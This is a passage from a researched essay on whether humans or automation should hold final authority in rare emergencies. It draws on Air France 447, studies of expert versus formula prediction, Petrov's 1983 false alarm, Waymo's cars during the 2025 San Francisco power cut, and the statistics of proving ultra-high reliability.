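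The stall warning sounded briefly at first, then continuously for 54 seconds. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot kept making nose-up inputs and the aircraft stalled. By then the blocked probes had mostly cleared, since the false readings lasted about a minute at most. When the captain returned, around a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died.

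The crew never mentioned the stall warning, and the BEA found that they never formally identified the stall. The equipment made the stall harder to recognise. When the indicated speed became very low, the computers rejected the measurements the warning depended on as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. It could then start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. The flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, also reappeared at times and may have encouraged the nose-up inputs.

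The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The automation had flown nearly all the cruise and handed over without warning when its information failed. Two pilots who had been monitoring then had to diagnose the fault and fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft is harder to control. They had less than a minute before the aircraft stalled.

But the co-pilots had probably never acquired the skill in the first place. The BEA found that neither had been trained to handle the aircraft manually, or to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, at high altitude. They belonged to Bainbridge's later generation, who had supervised automation in conditions they had hardly ever flown in by hand. Still, crews usually survived this kind of handover. The BEA examined more than a dozen other cases in which crews had lost airspeed readings at cruising altitude, and all of those aircraft had landed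 safely.

Supporters of human authority can cite the case because, in their view, the automation failed and left the crew with a confusing warning. Supporters of automatic action can cite it too, arguing that the safe response was simple enough for a computer, which could have held the pitch and thrust steady while the crew worked out what had happened. Airbus's designers had instead made the autopilot disconnect when its speed data became unreliable, assuming the pilots would be ready to take over.

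### Can training restore readiness?

The usual reply to Bainbridge is that airlines can train pilots better. On 12 February 2009, a few months before the Air France accident, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to an impending stall near Buffalo, New York, by pulling the nose up. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* says this was consistent with the simulator training of the time, which taught pilots to avoid losing height as they approached a stall. The NTSB then recommended training pilots on unexpected, fully developed stalls in which the autopilot disconnects. If poor training contributed to the captain's mistake, better training might have prevented it.

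A small experiment supports this up to a point. Ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator, knowing which failure was coming and repeating nearly the same version of it. Another ten practised the same failures without being told what to expect, and the timing, wind and affected side of the aircraft varied. Each group practised for about half an hour. All twenty pilots were then tested on a flight in which an engine lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

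That is a large difference for half an hour's practice, but the pilots took the test the same day, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The benefit also did not clearly extend to other kinds of failure. On a separate flight, the speed display gradually fell below the aircraft's true speed, a problem neither group had practised. The pilots who identified it took about two minutes on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The slow drift partly explains the delay, but two minutes is nearly half the time between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash of Flight 447.

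Ordinary refresher training may do even less. In the 747 study, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airlines. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may be limited to a few familiar faults.

Bainbridge had foreseen that a simulator can reproduce only faults someone has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as particular responses. She also thought that consulting procedures was an inadequate way to deal with unfamiliar events, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) expect the problem to grow because,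 as automation handles more of the familiar faults, the remaining surprises should become rarer and less alike.

Another remedy is to switch the automation off regularly. Of the 16 pilots in the 747 study, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Only two did so with all the automated guidance off, and none practised the older method of navigation. Casner and colleagues doubt that following the flight director's commands is enough to keep a pilot's instrument skills sharp. They recommend more practice at the mental tasks, in flight or in a simulator, because those are easier to forget. Manual practice on passenger flights also gives up some of the automation's protection on days when nothing is wrong.

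Better displays might keep people informed without requiring them to practise. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. After Flight 447, the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which would have shown the crew directly that the wing was stalling. But a display helps only if people look at it and believe it. Skitka's team added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half of their participants, and it made no difference to either kind of error. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

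Newer designs try to involve the pilot in each step. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, tried out an assistant that works through the checklist for an overheating engine. The display shows what the system is about to do and counts down to each action, so the pilot can stop it. Pilots disliked the assistant's spoken commentary, mainly because it might drown out more important sounds. Only four pilots took part, and the study relied on their opinions, so it is weak evidence that such a display would keep a crew ready to take over.

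All of these remedies need time to work. Bainbridge thought that people could gain time in moderately fast emergencies by using responses they had practised until they no longer had to think about them, such as setting pitch and thrust when the airspeed is unreliable. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". She concluded that engineers should not build the system if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

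## Do unfamiliar events favour human judgement?

Defenders of human authority expect people, even those out of practice, to do better than automation in events that designers did not foresee. Psychologists have tested a version of this claim since the 1950s by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. They have also studied what happens when experts overrule the formulas.

### The broken leg

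The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic exception in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula based on a man's habits gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, which takes no account of broken legs. They are so uncommon that the data behind the formula could hardly show their effect.

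This override is sound because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. The observer has probably never studied how injured people spend their evenings, but general knowledge about legs and plaster casts is enough. People who want a human to make the final decision in an unfamiliar emergency hope that someone on the spot will likewise see a fact the automation does not use and know what follows from it.

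Meehl nevertheless distrusted most overrides, because few clues rule out a formula's prediction as clearly as a broken leg rules out a trip to the cinema. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

Imagine a formula that is right about 90 people in every 100, and an observer who reverses its prediction whenever a certain clue appears. Each reversal either repairs a wrong prediction or spoils a right one. With made-up figures, a weak clue and a strong one might compare like this:

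| Clue | Wrong predictions repaired (out of 10) | Right predictions spoiled (out of 90) | Total right after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man looks tired | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| The man is badly injured | 3 | 1 | 92 |

More of the formula's wrong predictions involve tiredness than injury, but reversing its prediction for every tired person would still add more errors than it corrects, because so many tired people go to the cinema anyway. The formula makes nine right predictions for every wrong one (90 divided by 10), so reversing it reduces errors only if the clue is more than nine times as common among its wrong predictions as among its right ones. In the table, tiredness is six times as common and injury is 27 times as common.

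Unfamiliar conditions can lower that threshold by making the formula less accurate. If the formula were right in only 60 cases out of 100, a clue would have to be just over 1.5 times as common among the wrong predictions as among the right ones, and tiredness might easily meet that threshold. People can therefore gain an advantage in unfamiliar events without judging any better than usual. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) say in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that rule-based automation, including airliner autopilots, often performs poorly in novel situations.

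The clues a person relies on may also become unreliable, as the stall warning did on Air France Flight 447. Experience with working stall warnings would have misled the pilot.

### How overrides turn out

Evidence from ordinary work supports Meehl's distrust. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical methods were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The mechanical methods kept their advantage regardless of how experienced the experts were.

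Part of that advantage is consistency. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A formula avoids the inconsistency of people, who often reach different conclusions when given the same information twice. But consistency doesn't help when the formula doesn't fit the case, because it will give the same wrong answer every time.

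Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges chose no better than at random. The other 10 per cent performed better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. Some people can therefore recognise genuine exceptions to an algorithm's rule, but a court that gives every judge the same power to override will get mostly bad overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms, where managers who overruled a job test more often hired people who stayed for less time.

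People make the decisions in these studies repeatedly, from files and without time pressure. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with another example of this type, the parole of prisoners in Pennsylvania. Real exceptions are rare in such work, so most apparent exceptions are false. Real exceptions should be more common once something has plainly gone wrong in a cockpit or control room. The studies are therefore good evidence against letting crews overrule automation on a hunch during a normal flight, but much weaker evidence about what crews should do in an emergency.

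Some people reject the comparison with formulas altogether, but human judgement of a single case also relies on knowledge of other cases. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a group's record cannot give the chance that one particular delinquent will reoffend, because that depends on the pattern of his own life. A pilot might similarly say that no statistic applies to an emergency unlike any other. But what Meehl's observer knows about broken legs comes from other people who have broken theirs. If an emergency had nothing in common with any earlier event, the pilot would have no basis for judgement either.

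### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman built his career on experiments in which intuition failed, and Gary Klein built his on experts whose intuition worked. They set out to map their disagreement and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. Both treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned and the memory supplies the answer. Recognition can be trusted on two conditions:

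1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues to what is happening or about to happen.
2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Experts who forecast politics many years ahead fail the first condition, because history is too irregular to offer usable cues. Firefighters fail the second in Kahneman and Klein's example of a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. The building's behaviour follows from physics, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn it.

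Most rare emergencies resemble the skyscraper. Aircraft, reactors and power grids obey regular laws even while they are failing, so the cues usually exist, but the people on duty have probably had no chance to learn them. Long experience of related work may not fill the gap, because people can be expert at some parts of a job and not others. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable, for instance, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

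People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. People who monitor for rare emergencies face a milder version of this problem. Nearly all alarms are false, so an operator who dismisses one is nearly always right, and every uneventful shift strengthens a habit that will fail when the alarm is real.

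Experts cannot tell whether an intuition is reliable by how it feels. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. His assessments proved almost worthless, yet his feeling of certainty did not fade. A captain's confidence in an emergency is therefore a poor reason to trust the captain's judgement.

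However, the two conditions apply to recognition, and people can also reason. The DC-10 crew near Sioux City had never steered an airliner by thrust alone, but they knew that more thrust on one side would turn it. People can work out an answer this way without having met the situation before. Reasoning takes time, though, and it needs a correct starting point, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not have.

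### The fire in the basement

Klein's best evidence for human judgement comes from firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 challenging or unusual incidents. They picked out 156 moments when an officer could have acted in more than one way. In 127 of these, the officer recognised the situation as typical of its kind and did what usually worked, in most cases within a minute. The officers seldom felt that they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest what else they could have done.

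Only 11 of the decisions required an officer to invent a response to something unfamiliar. So even in incidents chosen for being difficult, commanders relied mostly on what they had seen many times before.

In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house became intensely hot and very quiet. The officer did not know what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which the officer had not suspected. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues explained that years of house fires had taught the officer how heat, noise and water normally go together, and that this fire did not fit the pattern.

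Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise. This ability is very promising for rare emergencies because it requires experience only of normal events. A pilot who has never seen a particular failure may still notice that the aircraft is behaving unusually.

But noticing a problem is not enough. Human judgement is most useful in an unfamiliar event when there is something safe to do while the cause is unknown. The officer never worked out what was wrong and did not need to, because leaving is the right response to almost any bad surprise in a burning house. A crew over the Atlantic cannot leave the aircraft. When an altimeter failed, most of the 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested strayed from their altitude even though they had noticed that something was wrong.

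The commanders also needed knowledge of causes when there was no simple solution. At a chemical plant, one of them faced a fire close to storage tanks that might explode. Foam would smother the fire, but the tanks needed water to cool them, and water would dilute the foam. The commander cooled the tanks first, judged from the steam and heat waves when they were safe, then shut off the water and applied the foam. The work was skilled, but runoff unexpectedly seeped into the basement of the building next door and created a new fire hazard, and the commander had to call for more crews and equipment.

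A fire at an oil pumping station was unfamiliar throughout. It took almost a week to contain, and Klein and colleagues did not consider the local firefighters experts in fighting it. The officers made many of their decisions in groups over several hours, and eventually brought in consultants. They could reason through their decisions instead of relying on recognition only because they had enough time.

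The interviews cannot show how often commanders' judgements are right. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide and did not grade the decisions, though they came across some errors. The officers also described memorable incidents, a few of them more than five years old. They would have had little reason to mention a false alarm, such as ordering a crew out of a house that then stayed standing.

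### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous human override took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of a missile from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov, who could not launch anything himself, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He told them it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds reached a satellite at an unlucky angle and looked like the glow of rocket engines.

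Petrov knew some things that the software did not use. He told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. This is close to a broken leg, because it concerns why countries attack, while the software only matched flashes of light to launches. Petrov also knew that the satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it.

The rest of Petrov's judgement was guesswork. Ground radar showed no missiles, but it could not detect them beyond the horizon, so it would have shown none at that stage of a real attack either. A surprise strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might also have begun with only a few missiles. In later interviews Petrov described a gut feeling, put the odds at about even, and said he was certain only once enough minutes had passed without an explosion. Nobody had ever seen a real attack on such a screen, so he could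 not have learned how one differed from a fault. His gut feeling therefore deserved little trust under Kahneman and Klein's second condition, though his argument about the five missiles was good.

He did not need to be sure, because one possible mistake was much worse than the other. If he had wrongly reported an attack, the Soviet Union might have started a nuclear war over a false alarm caused by sunlight. If he had wrongly reported a false alarm, his superiors would have lost several minutes before radar showed the missiles. That would have been a terrible loss in a real attack, but they might still have been able to respond. Like the officer in the burning house, he chose the less dangerous response while the cause was unknown.

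One correct call is poor evidence of a reliable method. A careful officer who recognised 95 per cent of false alarms and 95 per cent of real attacks would have a 95 per cent chance of being right about a single false alarm. An officer who tossed a coin would have a 50 per cent chance, and one who dismissed every warning would be certain to be right. A success like Petrov's is therefore less than twice as likely from the careful officer as from the coin-tosser. It is slightly more likely from the officer who dismisses everything than from the careful one, and only a real attack could distinguish between those two.

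On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian Airbus for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure of expert decision making, and it led the US Navy to begin a research programme on decisions under stress. Petrov's case does not prove that people should judge warnings, since the Vincennes crew judged wrongly, and nobody can work out a success rate from two cases chosen because they are famous.

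Another officer in Petrov's place might have believed the computer. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias in nuclear warning, but they think automation could also give leaders more time to decide by processing information faster. That extra time would help with the kind of judgement Petrov had to make, which depended more on reasoning than on recognition.

### Learned systems

Engineers train a learned system on many examples, so unlike the fixed rules and formulas discussed so far, it can respond to a situation for which nobody wrote a rule, provided that the situation is similar enough to those examples. Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem to apply to it as well, because it also needs regular cues and a chance to learn them. It can have many more chances than a person, since a company can train every car in its fleet on what the others have encountered, and a simulator can produce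 a million engine failures. But, as in pilot training, a simulator can rehearse only the failures that somebody has thought of.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations without human control, partly because false data could fool it and it could learn things its designers did not intend. AI has advanced a great deal since then. A system that can reason from general knowledge may be able to handle an emergency it has never met, as the Sioux City crew did. Finding out whether it would do better than a trained crew requires testing both on the same emergencies.

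*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of language models and 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Those models are now long out of date. Because the crisis was fictional, nobody can say whether the experts or the models chose better.

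### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco met an unfamiliar event on 20 December 2025, the same day that Autoland landed the King Air near Denver. A power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights across the area. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in the service. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

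Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above normal, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic as well as at dark signals.

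The city's transport agency, SFMTA, described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because staff were too busy to record everything.

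A small overload is enough to cause long delays. Suppose ten remote workers can together answer 20 requests a minute, but 22 arrive. The queue grows by two cars a minute, so after 55 minutes 110 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five and a half minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published the real ones. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the staff could absorb. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

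A dark traffic light was a familiar problem for the cars, but having so many at once was new. Stopping to request guidance is a safe response for a single car, much as leaving was for the crew in the burning house. But when dozens of cars stop at once, they can block the streets that ambulances need.

Defenders of human judgement can point out that a driver who had passed several dark traffic lights would have realised that the power was out and stopped wondering about each one. Meehl's observer used the same kind of general knowledge, but people had to add it to Waymo's system afterwards. The company can now mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, says that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

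Supporters of automation can reply that the cars were held up by the need for human approval. The cars crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully, and Waymo responded to the problem by having them request approval less often. Both descriptions are accurate, and this event doesn't give us enough evidence to choose between them. Nobody has compared the cars with human drivers at the same junctions that evening, and Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the power cut itself. SFMTA agrees that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

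The new setting should help in the next power cut, but SFMTA is also preparing for a major earthquake, which could start gas fires, damage roads and bring down communications. Cars might then need help with obstacles that the setting does not cover and be unable to reach the remote staff.

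## What can be measured before the emergency

Rare emergencies usually provide far too few cases to tell a good performer from a mediocre one, so it is hard to choose between a person and an automatic system by counting how often each has handled the emergency well. This comparison is easy for routine work, where cases accumulate quickly.

### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a system has handled *n* emergencies without a failure, each independent of the others and equally hard. If it really fails at a rate *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot reject is the 95 per cent upper limit, which comes from solving:

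(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*

After 30 emergencies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 emergencies with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

The approximation is poor for very short records, but the exact formula still works. Autoland's single landing in a real emergency rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. All 18 pilots whom Casner, Geven and Williams tested on familiar emergencies responded correctly, but a failure rate of 15 per cent could also have produced that result. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the actual failure rates. Garmin also has evidence about Autoland from tests and demonstrations, and the one landing adds very little to it.

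Comparing two parties takes even more cases. Suppose crews handle 90 per cent of a certain kind of emergency well and automation handles 95 per cent, so that automation halves the number of failures. Researchers would need about 435 emergencies handled by each party to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Only one party can be in charge of each real emergency, so at one emergency a year the comparison would take 870 years.

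The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Success rates | Emergencies needed for each party |
|---|---|
| 95 and 50 per cent | 15 |
| 95 and 90 per cent | 435 |
| 99 and 98 per cent | about 2,300 |

A few recorded cases can settle the comparison when one party is much better than the other, as with Autoland and an unconscious crew. Records help little when both are fairly good, which is when people argue most about who should make the final decision. Pooling the records of every airline would shorten the wait for enough cases, but it would also mix different aircraft, crews and kinds of emergency.

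### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's strictest safety standard is far stricter than any test can verify. In the US risk categories that Feary and Roth reproduce, an event is "extremely improbable" if it has a probability below one in a billion per operation or hour. Certification guidance applies this limit to failures that could destroy an airliner.

The figure of one failure per billion hours is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life. If each flies about 3,300 hours a year, the fleet flies about 100 million hours in all. At that failure rate, a given system has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

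Showing that a system meets the standard would take three billion flight hours without a failure, and the whole fleet would need 900 years to fly that long. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

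According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of running for another billion.

Repairing faults as they appear improves the software, but with diminishing returns. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that often cause trouble show up first, and the rest can stay hidden for a very long time. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and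 the only direct way to find out whether it has is more testing.

Engineers have other evidence, such as the record of the methods they used. But if ten earlier products built in the same way all met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh about a 92 per cent chance (11/12) of meeting it, which is far too low for a system whose failure would kill hundreds of people. Engineers can now prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, and can do so far more easily than in 1993, but such a proof cannot show that the specification suits real conditions. The computers on Qantas Flight 72, for example, followed a rule that the designers had not realised was dangerous.

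Backup systems help less than one might hope because some emergencies are hard for both the main system and its backup. Suppose two systems each fail in 5 per cent of emergencies. If their failures were independent, both would fail together in 0.25 per cent. But if all the failures occur in the hardest tenth of emergencies, where each system independently fails half the time, both will fail together in 2.5 per cent, ten times as often. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found this kind of overlap. The same overlap presumably occurs when a pilot backs up a computer, since ice that blocks the airspeed probes deprives both of the same information.

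Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. Aviation's software guidance called for good engineering practice but set no numerical failure rate, on the grounds that nobody could estimate one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidance assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests, so designers had to add separate protection. The British approach better reflects what tests can show, but it works only where a second safeguard is possible.

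Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that some reliability requirements had become stricter without matching progress in checking whether systems meet them. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the target for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

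### What driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are the best test of these limits because they gather experience faster than any airliner. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, estimated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

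Kalra and Paddock counted only road miles, but a company also has evidence from before the first journey, such as simulations and checks on the simpler systems that stop the car if its main software fails. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much this evidence can add. In their method, an assessor states a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. This belief could be made more specific in many ways, and the method uses the version that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test. Here, that means assigning the other 10 per cent to the possibility that the car is barely less safe than a human driver.

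The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is the safe one. The safe car would drive 69 million miles without a death about 99 per cent of the time, and the less safe car about 47 per cent of the time. A clean record over that distance slightly more than doubles the odds, to 19 to 1, or 95 per cent confidence. The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who started with only 10 per cent confidence would need 476 million.

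In the favourable case, the test raises the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent. Nearly all of the confidence comes from work done before the car drove anywhere, so the reduction in testing is justified only to the extent that there are good reasons for the initial 90 per cent.

A single death would greatly increase the mileage required. For a stricter target of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the same formula gives the confident assessor a requirement of about 186 million miles with no deaths. With one death, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles. Their method has to allow for the possibility that a safe car would be almost perfect. Such a car would almost never cause a death, so a death would be strong evidence that the car was unsafe.

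Waymo reported in September 2026 that its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June, a distance that seemed far off in 2016. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that they probably drove more than 100 million of those miles in seven months. By Waymo's count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

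Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and deaths alone are too few to show much. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died over 270 million miles. If nobody had died, the upper limit on the cars' death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. With one death, the limit would be about 1.8, too high to show that the cars were even as safe as human drivers.

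Whether Waymo's death count is zero depends on which crashes it includes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so excluding such deaths only from Waymo's total would make the comparison unfair.

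The large drop in serious injuries is much better evidence. A car that avoids most severe impacts should also avoid most deaths, unless deaths mainly come from a kind of crash it handles badly. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The national death rate also includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

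Software updates cause another difficulty. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test miles support a claim about reliability only for the version of the software that drove them. Waymo is moving its newest system to a different model of car and preparing to open in four more cities. Under Zhao and colleagues' calculation, all 69 million miles would count towards a new version if an assessor were certain that it was no worse than the old one. If the assessor were only 99 per cent sure, the new version would need another 19 million miles without a death.

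At 80 per cent it would need about 170 million, more than twice as many as the original version. The figure is higher even though the assessor has more evidence than before, because the strong initial belief was about the old version's safety, and the assessor believes only that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor with good independent reasons to trust the new version could use those instead.

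This mileage doesn't measure reliability in an emergency as unusual as the San Francisco power cut. Each citywide power cut counts as roughly one case, because all the cars in it depend on the same overloaded staff.

### Which past events count

All these calculations assume that someone has already decided which events to count. To estimate an event's probability, people group it with a set of past cases, called its reference class. An event belongs to many reference classes, which can give very different probabilities.

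On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. It lost nearly all thrust in both engines, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. Before that flight, someone estimating how well crews would handle such an event could have counted it in several ways. The figures below are invented:

| The event counted as | Past cases | Ending in an accident | Estimated failure rate |
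|---|---|---|---|
| An engine failure | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 per cent |
| A bird strike that damages an engine | 400 | 2 | 0.5 per cent |
| A failure of both engines | 20 | 8 | 40 per cent |
| A failure of both engines low over a city | 1 | 0 | 0 per cent |

Every description in the table fits the flight, yet the estimated failure rates range from zero to 40 per cent. The broad classes contain many cases, but nearly all are milder emergencies in which one engine kept running. The narrowest class fits best but contains only one case, which is compatible with any failure rate up to 95 per cent.

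The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In the table that might be the 400 bird strikes, but a bird strike that damages one engine is a poor guide to losing both. The 20 double failures are fewer but more relevant, and recognising this takes knowledge of how aircraft fly, which the counts don't provide. Meehl's observer used the same kind of knowledge to decide that a broken leg mattered.

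Software engineers face this problem whenever they use one product's record to vouch for another. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two sources of error. A sample may misrepresent the group it comes from, which more data can correct, or the new product may not belong to that group because it has some important feature that none of the others had. They say nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs, so they cannot say whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system.

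The choice also affects comparisons between people and machines in events as ordinary as car crashes. Companies with driverless cars report many minor bumps that human drivers would not usually report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that its researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and judged that drivers would probably have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with human crashes from police records would have made the cars look more than four times as dangerous as a like-for-like count would.

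The researchers still had to decide case by case what a reasonable person would have reported. They counted a crash if an airbag deployed, for instance, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Other sensible rules would have given a different number of crashes.

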